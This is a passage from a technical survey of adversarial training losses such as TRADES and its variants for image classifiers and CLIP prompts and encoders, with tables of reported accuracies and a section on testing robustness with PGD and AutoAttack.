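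Later papers differ on how to handle these images. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) argues that matching the clean and perturbed predictions is unnecessary, or even harmful, when the model misclassifies the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim) keeps a penalty but makes it stronger for images vulnerable to attack, whether or not the model classifies them correctly.

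### Choosing β

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of β and tested each model with twenty steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each additional point of robustness comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 2 added 3.5 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

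The usual setting today is β = 6, which Zhang and colleagues chose for their main experiments, although this sweep stops at 5. On the page for their released code, they suggest any value from 1 to 10.

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) helps to explain why the penalty needs so much more weight than the clean loss by writing both methods with KL divergences. Standard adversarial training minimises the divergence from the label to the perturbed prediction. TRADES replaces this with two divergences, one from the label to the clean prediction and one from the clean prediction to the perturbed one. If KL divergence were an ordinary distance, these two could never add up to less than the direct divergence, but it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. In the two-point example with β = 1, TRADES gives a loss of 0.444, compared with 0.540 for standard adversarial training. The TRADES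 loss is lower because, for small changes in the logits, cross-entropy with the label grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence between the two predictions grows with its square, and a large β compensates for this.

The effective balance between the two loss terms also changes during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs. A newly initialized network gives nearly the same prediction for every image, so an attacker can hardly change its prediction and the penalty is close to zero.

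### The original comparison

The results that made TRADES popular came from a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, tested with twenty steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β at 6, TRADES gained 9.6 points of robustness and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With β at 1, it gained on both measures. A TRADES entry also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, against about 2,000 submissions. To fool it, attackers had to change images by 11.41% more on average, measured by Euclidean distance, than to fool the runner-up.

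Much of TRADES's original 9.6-point lead seems to have come from a weak baseline. In Wang and colleagues' later comparison on the same architecture, standard adversarial training scored 52.68% at its best checkpoint and TRADES scored 56.40%, a gap of 3.7 points. Stronger attacks later reduced the accuracy of the published TRADES model from 56.61% to 52.92%, according to the list that Zhang and colleagues keep with their code. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines runs in which PGD overstates robustness.

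### Decoupled KL

Cui, Tian and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keep the structure of TRADES and change the penalty. They begin by proving that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logits for the clean and perturbed images, and let $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ mark a quantity that training treats as a constant. The equivalent loss is

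$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{sg}(p_jp_k)\big[(a_j-a_k)-\mathrm{sg}(b_j-b_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j \mathrm{sg}(p_j)\log q_j$$

The first part is a weighted squared error. It compares the gap between each pair of classes in the clean logits with the same gap in the perturbed logits, and its gradient reaches only the clean logits. With two classes, that gradient is the $p(1-p)(u-v)$ given earlier. The second part is cross-entropy with the clean prediction as the target, and its gradient reaches only the perturbed logits.

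Separating the parts allows each to be changed on its own. Cui and colleagues first let gradients from the squared error flow through the perturbed logits as well. They then change its weights, $p_jp_k$, which depend on the model's prediction for a single image and so emphasise the wrong class when that prediction is wrong. The new weights use the average prediction over all training images with the same true label.

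The follow-up paper *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an improved version of TRADES and adds the changes one by one. It tests them on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Penalty | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, otherwise unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% |
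| Squared error moves both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Also with flatter weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Flatter weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

In the second row, the decoupled form performs about the same as KL, which is consistent with the proof. Letting the squared error move both sets of logits hardly helps. Most of the robustness comes from flattening the weights by raising each one to the power 0.4. This narrows the differences between class pairs. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.009 differ by a factor of 28 before the change and by less than 4 after it. The class averages mainly improve clean accuracy. The earlier paper had attributed the combined gain to the class averages alone.

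The new penalty improves robust accuracy, but the gain shrinks with more data. With 50 million generated training images, the penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 38.83% to 39.18%. With 20 million, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.31% to 67.75%, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Without generated images, the method scored 57.09% on CIFAR-10, so the extra data mattered far more than the choice of penalty.

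### Using both losses in the attack

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, move the KL divergence from the training loss to the attack. Like Robey and colleagues, they object that an attack can raise the cross-entropy without changing the predicted class. Their first method, SPP (single point perturbation), searches for the perturbation that maximises

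$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

and then trains with plain cross-entropy on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images.

The label term stops the attack from correcting the model's mistakes. For the second input of the two-point example, the objective is 0.924 at a logit of 0.4 and 0.609 at −0.2, so SPP moves away from the correct label, as the standard attack does. But adding KL does not directly solve the problem Wei and colleagues describe, because the divergence can also grow without changing the predicted class. Robey and colleagues' margin loss targets errors more directly.

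The second method, SCP (structured confidence perturbation), replaces the search with one step. For small perturbations,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction of change in the image. The most sensitive direction is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image, $F$ has 3,072 rows and columns, but Wei and colleagues show how to get the eigenvector from a ten-by-ten matrix, one row per class. SCP changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the eigenvector's signs.

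This direction is optimal when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, so taking its signs is only an approximation under a per-pixel budget. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector also gives a valid eigenvector, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two. On the logistic classifier, one raises the logit by 0.3 and the other lowers it by the same amount, so SCP can help the model as easily as hurt it.

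With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SPP scored 81.90% on clean images and 70.15% under AutoAttack, SCP scored 82.69% and 70.47%, and TRADES scored 80.72% and 64.93%. The AutoAttack scores are not comparable with the others in this section because the attack was limited to perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Training allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, which can add up to a length of 1.74, so the test was much milder than AutoAttack at 8/255 would be.

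Wei and colleagues attribute SPP's advantage to the combined attack, citing an ablation that compares cross-entropy alone, KL alone and both. But the ablation's first two rows repeat the paper's results for PGD training and TRADES, and TRADES also has a different training loss from SPP, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the loss. A fairer test would keep SPP's training loss fixed and change only the attack. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on MART, replacing cross-entropy with KL in the attack, and found no benefit, though they didn't try combining cross-entropy and KL.

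## Applying the TRADES loss to encoders and prompts

Li and colleagues trained their prompts with cross-entropy on perturbed images and wrote that the objective "can be easily extended" to TRADES. The extension uses the clean cross-entropy and KL penalty from the previous section, both computed from CLIP's class probabilities.

### The objective for a prompt and for an encoder

Let $v$ be the context vectors and $p(x; v)$ CLIP's class probabilities for an image $x$, temperature included, when $v$ precedes each class name. The TRADES objective on a mini-batch is

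$$\min_v \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i; v)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i; v)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta_i; v)\big)\Big]$$

To train the image encoder instead, the defender fixes the prompts and makes the encoder's weights $\theta$ the variable:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i; \theta)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i; \theta)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta_i; \theta)\big)\Big]$$

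Code written for APT or TeCoA needs four changes:

1. The attack raises the KL divergence from the clean prediction, not the cross-entropy with the label. The program computes the clean prediction before the attack and treats it as a constant until the attack ends.
2. The attack can't start at the clean image, where the divergence has zero gradient. APT's random start already avoids this.
3. The clean images need their own forward pass. A frozen image encoder always gives the same embedding for the same image, so prompt training can compute each clean embedding once and store it, unless the program randomly crops or flips the images. Encoder training has to repeat the pass after every update and backpropagate through it.
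4. In the update, gradients flow through both predictions. For a prompt, both use the same text embeddings, so one forward and one backward pass through the text encoder is enough.

The two versions differ in what they can do about an attack. Suppose a perturbation moves the unit-length image embedding from $f$ to $f'$, and let $w_k$ be the unit-length text embedding of class $k$. The logit gap between classes $j$ and $k$ then changes by

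$$\frac{(f'-f)\cdot(w_j-w_k)}{\tau}$$

The KL penalty is zero exactly when this change is zero for every pair of classes. Encoder training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the shift $f'-f$. Prompt training can only move the text embeddings. It can make their differences nearly perpendicular to the shift, or it can make all the embeddings the same, which brings the penalty to zero but leaves predictions that don't depend on the image. Only the clean cross-entropy term opposes this second outcome, and a large β can outweigh it.

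### Why β depends on the temperature

The usual β of 6 comes from CIFAR-10 classifiers, and Teymourian and colleagues still used it for all their TRADES runs on that dataset. This value has no special meaning for CLIP, because the size of the KL penalty depends heavily on the temperature.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct class and 0.25 to a wrong one, and an attack changes these to 0.25 and 0.28. The table compares the loss terms for raw similarities and for similarities multiplied by 100, as in CLIP.

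| | Raw similarities | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probability of the correct class | 0.512 | 0.993 |
| Probability under attack | 0.493 | 0.047 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.668 | 0.0067 |
| KL divergence | 0.0008 | 2.99 |
| 6 × KL divergence | 0.0048 | 17.9 |

The attack changes the predicted class in both columns. With β at 6, the penalty makes up more than 99.9% of the loss on this image with the temperature scale and less than 1% without it, so someone who left out the scale would be training almost entirely on clean images.

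No single factor converts β from one temperature to another, because the effect of temperature on the divergence depends on how far the attack moves the similarities. The scale of 100 multiplies the divergence by about 3,700 in this example, but it would multiply it by only about 380 if the attack lowered the first similarity from 0.30 to 0.29. The defender therefore has to search for β again whenever the temperature changes.

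The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters more when similarities are multiplied by CLIP's scale of 100. With raw similarities, the divergence is 0.0008 in either order. With the scale applied, it is 2.99 from the clean prediction to the perturbed one, as in TRADES, and 4.58 in the reverse order.

### TRADES with prompts in both encoders

TRADES has three parts: cross-entropy on clean images, a KL penalty between the model's own clean and perturbed predictions, and an attack that maximises this penalty. Among the methods covered here, only FAP has all three, and it adds a factor of its own. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, designed it for small training sets. FAP trains two vectors in each of the first nine layers of the image encoder, and a learned linear projection turns these into vectors for the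 text encoder. Its loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,\big[1+\cos(f(x), f(x+\delta))\big]\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ takes the place of β. The factor in square brackets runs from 0 to 2. Training lowers the product, so it pulls the two predictions together while pushing the two image embeddings apart. This is the opposite of what FARE does. Zhou and colleagues added the factor because, with plain TRADES, some perturbed embeddings stayed very close to the clean ones, and they thought such weak perturbations taught the model little. Because KL multiplies the factor, the push vanishes for images whose prediction is already stable.

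The ablation used a ViT-B/32, a perturbation budget of 1/255 and a 100-step PGD attack at test time. The model was trained on half of each dataset's classes and tested on both halves.

| Loss | Training classes, clean | Training classes, robust | New classes, clean | New classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on perturbed images | 57.96% | 30.10% | 43.73% | 19.01% |
| Cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images | 48.18% | 26.57% | 36.52% | 16.41% |
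| TRADES | 71.20% | 37.70% | 49.52% | 21.18% |
| TRADES with FAP's factor | 70.60% | 39.15% | 51.79% | 23.65% |

On the training classes, plain TRADES accounts for most of the improvement over standard adversarial training, and FAP's factor adds 1.5 points of robustness. On new classes, the factor adds slightly more robustness than the switch to TRADES does.

The second row is suspicious, though, because adding a loss on clean images should not lower clean accuracy by ten points. A likely explanation is that some of the cross-entropy runs failed. Zhou and colleagues describe such failures when there were few training images, with the loss sometimes no longer falling soon after training began. Either training on the clean images first or using the two-term loss solved the problem.

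Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained AdvVLP, a design with independent vectors in the two encoders, with each loss. Switching from cross-entropy to FAP's loss raised clean accuracy on the training classes from 58.95% to 70.06% and robust accuracy from 32.37% to 39.04%. The standard deviation of clean accuracy between runs fell from 11.67 points to 1.30. On new classes, robust accuracy rose by only 0.87 points, well within the variation between runs.

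The advantage nearly disappears when AdvVLP trains on ImageNet, with 16 images from each of the thousand classes. Zhou and colleagues tested these prompts on eleven datasets with two of AutoAttack's attacks at 1/255. Average robust accuracy was 16.98% with cross-entropy and 17.77% with FAP's loss, but without EuroSAT the gain falls from 0.79 points to 0.1. So the loss seems to help mainly by preventing failed runs on small datasets.

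An earlier version of FAP also reached the solution in which the penalty is zero and the model ignores the difference between images. That version projected from the text vectors to the image vectors, and on some datasets the KL penalty fell to zero early in training while the clean loss stayed high. Zhou and colleagues reversed the projection, which gives the text vectors less freedom. This raised clean accuracy on the training classes from 64.81% to 70.60% and robust accuracy from 35.26% to 39.15%. With cross-entropy as the loss, reversing the projection made almost no difference.

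Their results for several values of $\lambda$ show where more weight on the penalty stops helping:

| Accuracy | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 2.5$ | $\lambda = 3.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training classes, clean | 71.95% | 70.60% | 68.44% | 66.49% |
| Training classes, robust | 36.31% | 39.15% | 41.38% | 39.04% |
| New classes, clean | 52.47% | 51.79% | 48.49% | 41.57% |
| New classes, robust | 22.34% | 23.65% | 23.90% | 20.64% |

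As $\lambda$ rises from 2.5 to 3.5, clean and robust accuracy both fall. When the two embeddings are close together, FAP's factor is near 2, so a $\lambda$ of 2.5 acts like a β of almost 5.

### Using the original CLIP as a reference

The TRADES regularizer compares the current model's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs. To help preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining, a defender can also compare the model with a frozen copy of the original CLIP, as FARE does with embeddings.

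Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, do this for prompts. Their method, CAPT, starts from a TeCoA encoder and trains vectors in both encoders. Let $p_0(x)$ be the frozen model's prediction on the clean image. The loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_0(x)\big)\Big]$$

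The first KL term is the TRADES penalty with its two distributions swapped, possibly only because the formula follows the argument order of PyTorch's KL function. CAPT describes only the usual label-based attack, so it uses the TRADES loss without the TRADES attack.

The weight $\alpha$ is meant to favour whichever clean prediction is more reliable. If $L_0$ and $L$ are the clean cross-entropies of the frozen and the trained model, the published formula is

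$$\alpha = \frac{e^{L_0}}{e^{L_0}+e^{L}}$$

This does the reverse. If the frozen model has a loss of 2.0 (a probability of only 0.14 for the correct class) and the trained model has a loss of 0.5 (a probability of 0.61), then $\alpha$ is 0.82, and the worse prediction gets most of the weight. Minus signs in the exponents would match the stated intention, so the sign is worth checking when implementing CAPT.

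Yang and colleagues compared the parts of the loss on Stanford Cars, with 16 images per class:

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on perturbed images | 44.35% | 36.70% |
| Cross-entropy on clean images | 74.97% | 8.47% |
| Clean cross-entropy and own-prediction penalty | 73.88% | 33.24% |
| Clean cross-entropy and frozen-CLIP penalty | 75.69% | 29.44% |
| All of CAPT | 76.07% | 35.65% |

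Compared with adversarial cross-entropy, the TRADES-style loss in the third row lowers robustness by 3.5 points and raises clean accuracy by 29.5 points. Adding the frozen model raises both by about two points. The ablation doesn't state its perturbation budget, and its scores for CAPT match neither the 1/255 nor the 4/255 results for the same dataset, so these rows can only be compared with each other.

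CAPT's $\lambda$ is 100, far above FAP's range. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, CAPT beat APT with a shared context at 4/255, scoring 60.98% on clean images and 21.73% under attack, against 40.78% and 12.17%. At 1/255 it was more accurate on clean images, 64.34% against 58.02%, but less robust, 38.93% against 40.83%. With one image per class, its robustness at 1/255 was 29.87%, below the 38.49% of hand-written prompts. CAPT also trains vectors inside the image encoder, which APT doesn't, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the loss.

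For encoder weights, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, introduced PMG-AFT, which adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss:

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta)+a\,D\big(p(x+\delta), p_0(x+\delta)\big)+b\,D\big(p(x+\delta), p(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. PMG-AFT is standard adversarial training with added penalties rather than TRADES, because its main loss is cross-entropy on perturbed images and the attack raises that same cross-entropy. Its last term does resemble the TRADES penalty. The published softmax omits the temperature, and copying it literally would greatly weaken both penalties.

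The middle term compares the two models on the perturbed image, whereas CAPT uses the frozen model's prediction on the clean one. The frozen model's prediction on the perturbed image is a questionable target. At the start of training the two models are identical, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the other, and the term favours the wrong answer. Later the models differ, and the perturbation may affect the frozen one less.

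PMG-AFT still did better than TeCoA. When trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, its average accuracy over fifteen other datasets was 4.99 points higher than TeCoA's on adversarial images and 8.72 points higher on clean ones. But the frozen reference doesn't stop the encoder from fitting its training data. When Xing and colleagues trained PMG-AFT on adversarial ImageNet images, it classified clean ImageNet images more accurately than the original CLIP. They take this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the dataset.

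### Replacing the KL divergence

A penalty on perturbed images can use cross-entropy with the label instead of KL. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) tried both in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*. Their method, ADAPT, works on an ordinary vision transformer with no text encoder. It trains vectors at every layer, the layer that embeds the patches, and a linear classifier, which together hold 820,000 parameters, about 1% of the model. It is unrelated to the ADAPT of Chen and colleagues, which trains text prompts with decoys.

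The loss is clean cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. Both versions use the same attack, which raises the cross-entropy, so the KL version uses the TRADES loss but not the TRADES attack.

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 79.05% | 38.27% | 19.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | KL | 68.43% | 40.21% | 18.05% |
| Imagenette | Cross-entropy | 59.95% | 31.34% | 13.81% |
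| Imagenette | KL | 63.16% | 37.61% | 10.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 60.20% | 22.15% | 7.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 50.63% | 21.77% | 5.94% |

KL looks more robust under PGD on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but cross-entropy leads by two or three points under AutoAttack on all three datasets. AutoAttack is the better guide because its scores are so much lower that ten steps of PGD must be missing many errors. Cross-entropy also scored higher on CIFAR-10 under RayS, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, with 43.05% against 40.09%.

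The same experiments show that TRADES can fail badly when the training attack ignores the prompt. Eskandar and colleagues ran a version that computed its perturbations on the frozen transformer without the trained vectors. The resulting model scored 92.64% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 89.65% under PGD that also left out those vectors. When PGD included them, accuracy fell to 3.17%. Standard adversarial training with the same mistake fell to 3.04%. TRADES training for prompts therefore has to run every attack step through the current prompt, as APT does.

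*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) trains low-rank updates to CLIP and calls its loss "TRADES-inspired". It replaces the KL penalty with a cosine loss between the clean and perturbed image embeddings, and it computes cross-entropy on perturbed images instead of clean ones. The attack also uses the label, so none of the three parts of TRADES remains. The cosine loss does not depend on the text, so it penalises some shifts that cannot change the prediction. It also pulls the clean and perturbed embeddings together, whereas FAP's factor pushes them apart. Both papers report gains, so it is doubtful that either term is the main reason for them.

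DAC-LoRA's other change is a curriculum that starts with weak attacks. If $g$ is the gradient at the perturbed image, the quantity

$$c = \epsilon\sum_i|g_i|-\sum_i\delta_i g_i$$

estimates how much further the attacker could raise the loss, using a linear approximation. It is zero when every value already sits at the edge of the budget that its gradient favours. PGD stops once $c$ falls below a threshold, and the threshold falls to zero during training.

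With four images per class and a ViT-B/16, fixed-strength adversarial training of the low-rank updates collapsed on the pets dataset, to 4.80% clean and 3.24% robust accuracy. DAC-LoRA scored 81.98% and 44.45%. The two runs differ in both the loss and the curriculum, so the comparison can't show which one prevented the collapse. The test perturbation budget is also uncertain, because Umrajkar gives it as 8/255, but the ablation lists the same scores under 2/255 and a result of 27.45% under 8/255.

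### Which loss to choose

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) has the broadest comparison of standard adversarial training and TRADES for fine-tuning. It adds a linear classifier to each of 40 pretrained image models, which have 5 to 90 million parameters, and trains them with both losses on six small datasets, each with 1,020 to 6,922 training images. Each combination of model, loss and dataset gets its own search for learning rates and weight decay, within the same limit on computing time.

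Both losses use the same attack, which takes ten steps of APGD to increase the cross-entropy within a perturbation budget of 4/255. This keeps the comparison simple, but it means the TRADES runs don't use the original KL attack. They also fix β at 1, since standard adversarial training has no equivalent weight to tune. The tests cover clean images, AutoAttack under three norms, and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

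TRADES did better than standard adversarial training when all weights were trained for fifty epochs. Counting from the published scores, which sum accuracy over all datasets and tests, TRADES scored higher on 34 of the 40 models, with an average gain of about 8.5 percentage points. It scored higher on 18 of the 19 largest models. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, gave the best result with TRADES, averaging 66%, compared with 53% for the same network with standard adversarial training.

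Convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention gained the most from TRADES. For pure attention models, TRADES and standard adversarial training had similar average rankings. CLIP's usual image encoder is a pure attention model, but the tested model most like it, a ViT-B pretrained with CLIP's method, averaged 42.8% with TRADES and 28.5% with standard adversarial training. Eskandar and colleagues found a smaller gain when they fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. TRADES scored 84.02% on clean images and 36.48% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.42% and 34.77% for standard adversarial training.

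With less training, the choice of loss mattered less than the starting model. When training updated only the classifier, or updated all weights for five epochs, models that were already robust took the top three places in each case. Each loss accounted for three of those six places.

The evidence for switching to TRADES when training a robust encoder further is weak. All the robust models in the study came from standard adversarial training. On five of the six datasets, the best of them after fifty more epochs used TRADES, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports this as significant, with a p-value of 0.041. But half of the candidates used TRADES, and a fair coin gives at least five heads in six throws about 11% of the time.

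The overall result doesn't prove that a KL penalty gives more robustness. Two of the five tests in the summed score are clean images and common corruptions, and accuracy on the two is closely correlated. A β of 1 favours clean accuracy, so part of the gain may come from those tests. Besides the penalty, TRADES differs from standard adversarial training by training on clean images, so the clean term could explain much of the gain.

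ADAPT comes closest to isolating the penalty's effect in prompt training, because both of its versions include the clean term and use the same attack. The KL version did slightly worse than the cross-entropy version under AutoAttack. But Eskandar and colleagues report only one setting for each penalty, and clean accuracy differs by up to 10.6 points, so a different $\lambda$ might change which penalty does better. FAP's comparison on AdvVLP keeps the prompts fixed but changes both the clean term and the penalty. Neither experiment is as well controlled as the study of 40 models, and neither trains a text prompt alone.

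TRADES is the better first choice for fine-tuning all of an encoder's weights on a small labelled dataset, if there is enough memory to hold the clean and perturbed passes together. There is good reason to include a clean term when training prompts, especially with few images per class, but KL has not been shown to work better than cross-entropy in the penalty. A defender can test this on a particular task by keeping the clean term and the attack fixed, trying several weights for each penalty, and comparing robust accuracy between models with the same clean accuracy.

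## Testing whether the trained model is robust

A comparison of losses is only as good as the attack behind it. If the attack takes too few steps, follows a useless gradient or uses the wrong prompt, it misses errors, and the model looks more robust than it is. A careful test has four steps:

1. Fix the threat model before looking at any results. This means the test images, the budget and what the attacker knows, including the text prompt.
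2. Run PGD with more steps than in training.
3. Run AutoAttack.
4. Adapt the attack to whatever the defence adds to an ordinary classifier.

### Why a PGD score is an upper bound

A test can try only some of the perturbations in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Let $C_i$ be the perturbations that the test tries on image $i$, including no perturbation at all. The measured robust accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in C_i}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

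where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Since $C_i$ is only part of $\mathcal{S}$, the minimum over $C_i$ can't be lower than the minimum over $\mathcal{S}$, so $\hat{A}$ can't be lower than the true value. Another attack adds perturbations to $C_i$, which can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

When a test combines several attacks, an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. In a small example from Croce and colleagues' RobustBench documentation, the model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. One of AutoAttack's attacks fooled the model on 19 of those 46, and another fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The model's robust accuracy was therefore 52% (26 of 50 images), compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack.

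### More steps than in training

APT trains with three attack steps, but Li and colleagues tested it with 100 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ from a random start. A model can learn to resist a three-step search without resisting a longer one, so passing a test that repeats the training attack is weak evidence of robustness.

However, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations at most fixed step sizes, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. The choice of loss mattered more in their tests on 43 models. Under PGD with momentum, at the fixed step size that most often worked best, the models classified an average of 54.84% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy and 50.42% when it used a margin between logits. Adapting the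 step size during the attack lowered each figure by only about one percentage point.

Raising the budget to 0.5 is a simple check on the test code. An attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. If a CIFAR-10 model still scores well above 10%, the attack isn't working.

### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that researchers don't have to tune anything for each model:

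| Attack | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | The highest cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | A perturbation that puts a chosen wrong class ahead | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Errors, by random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

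The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.

**APGD** is PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, to explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.

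**The DLR loss** (difference of logits ratio) avoids a weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\nabla_x z_j$$

When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is nearly 1, every other $p_j$ is nearly 0, and the gradient is almost zero. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack, but floating-point rounding can make it exactly zero at a pixel, and PGD then stops changing that pixel. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was exactly zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, made the same PGD attack far more effective.

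The DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between logits:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves this loss unchanged but reduces cross-entropy from 0.143 to almost zero. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100, so a loss that doesn't depend on scale is useful for CLIP too. The targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with the target class's logit and also uses the fourth-largest logit in the denominator, so it can't run on a two-class task such as PCAM.

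The four attacks fail on different models. On one defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the targeted version left none. On another, FAB found no errors and targeted APGD left 32.34% correct, but Square Attack left only 20.44%, and the four together left 18.50%. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, targeted APGD alone comes within a few tenths of a point of the full set, so the faster two-attack version that Schlarmann and colleagues used is often adequate, although it can overestimate the robustness of a model whose gradients are misleading.

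### Published models under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. These are the results for some of the training methods covered earlier, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES):

| Training method | Clean | Reported robust | AutoAttack |
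|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original model of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Standard, later ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |
| Standard, with early stopping | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
| TRADES, original model | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Free training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| FGSM with random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |

The original TRADES model and the model from Mądry and colleagues each lost about three points, so TRADES kept its nine-point lead. But the early-stopped model, which used standard adversarial training on a wider network, did as well as TRADES. Several defences with better reported results than the model from Mądry and colleagues turned out to be worse, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

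AutoAttack's score is an upper bound as well. The 52.92% now listed for the original TRADES model is slightly below AutoAttack's 53.08%.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so it can miss a weakness in an unusual defence. RobustBench accepts only models that have useful gradients, give the same output every time and don't run an optimisation for each image. Other defences need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed using knowledge of how the defence works.

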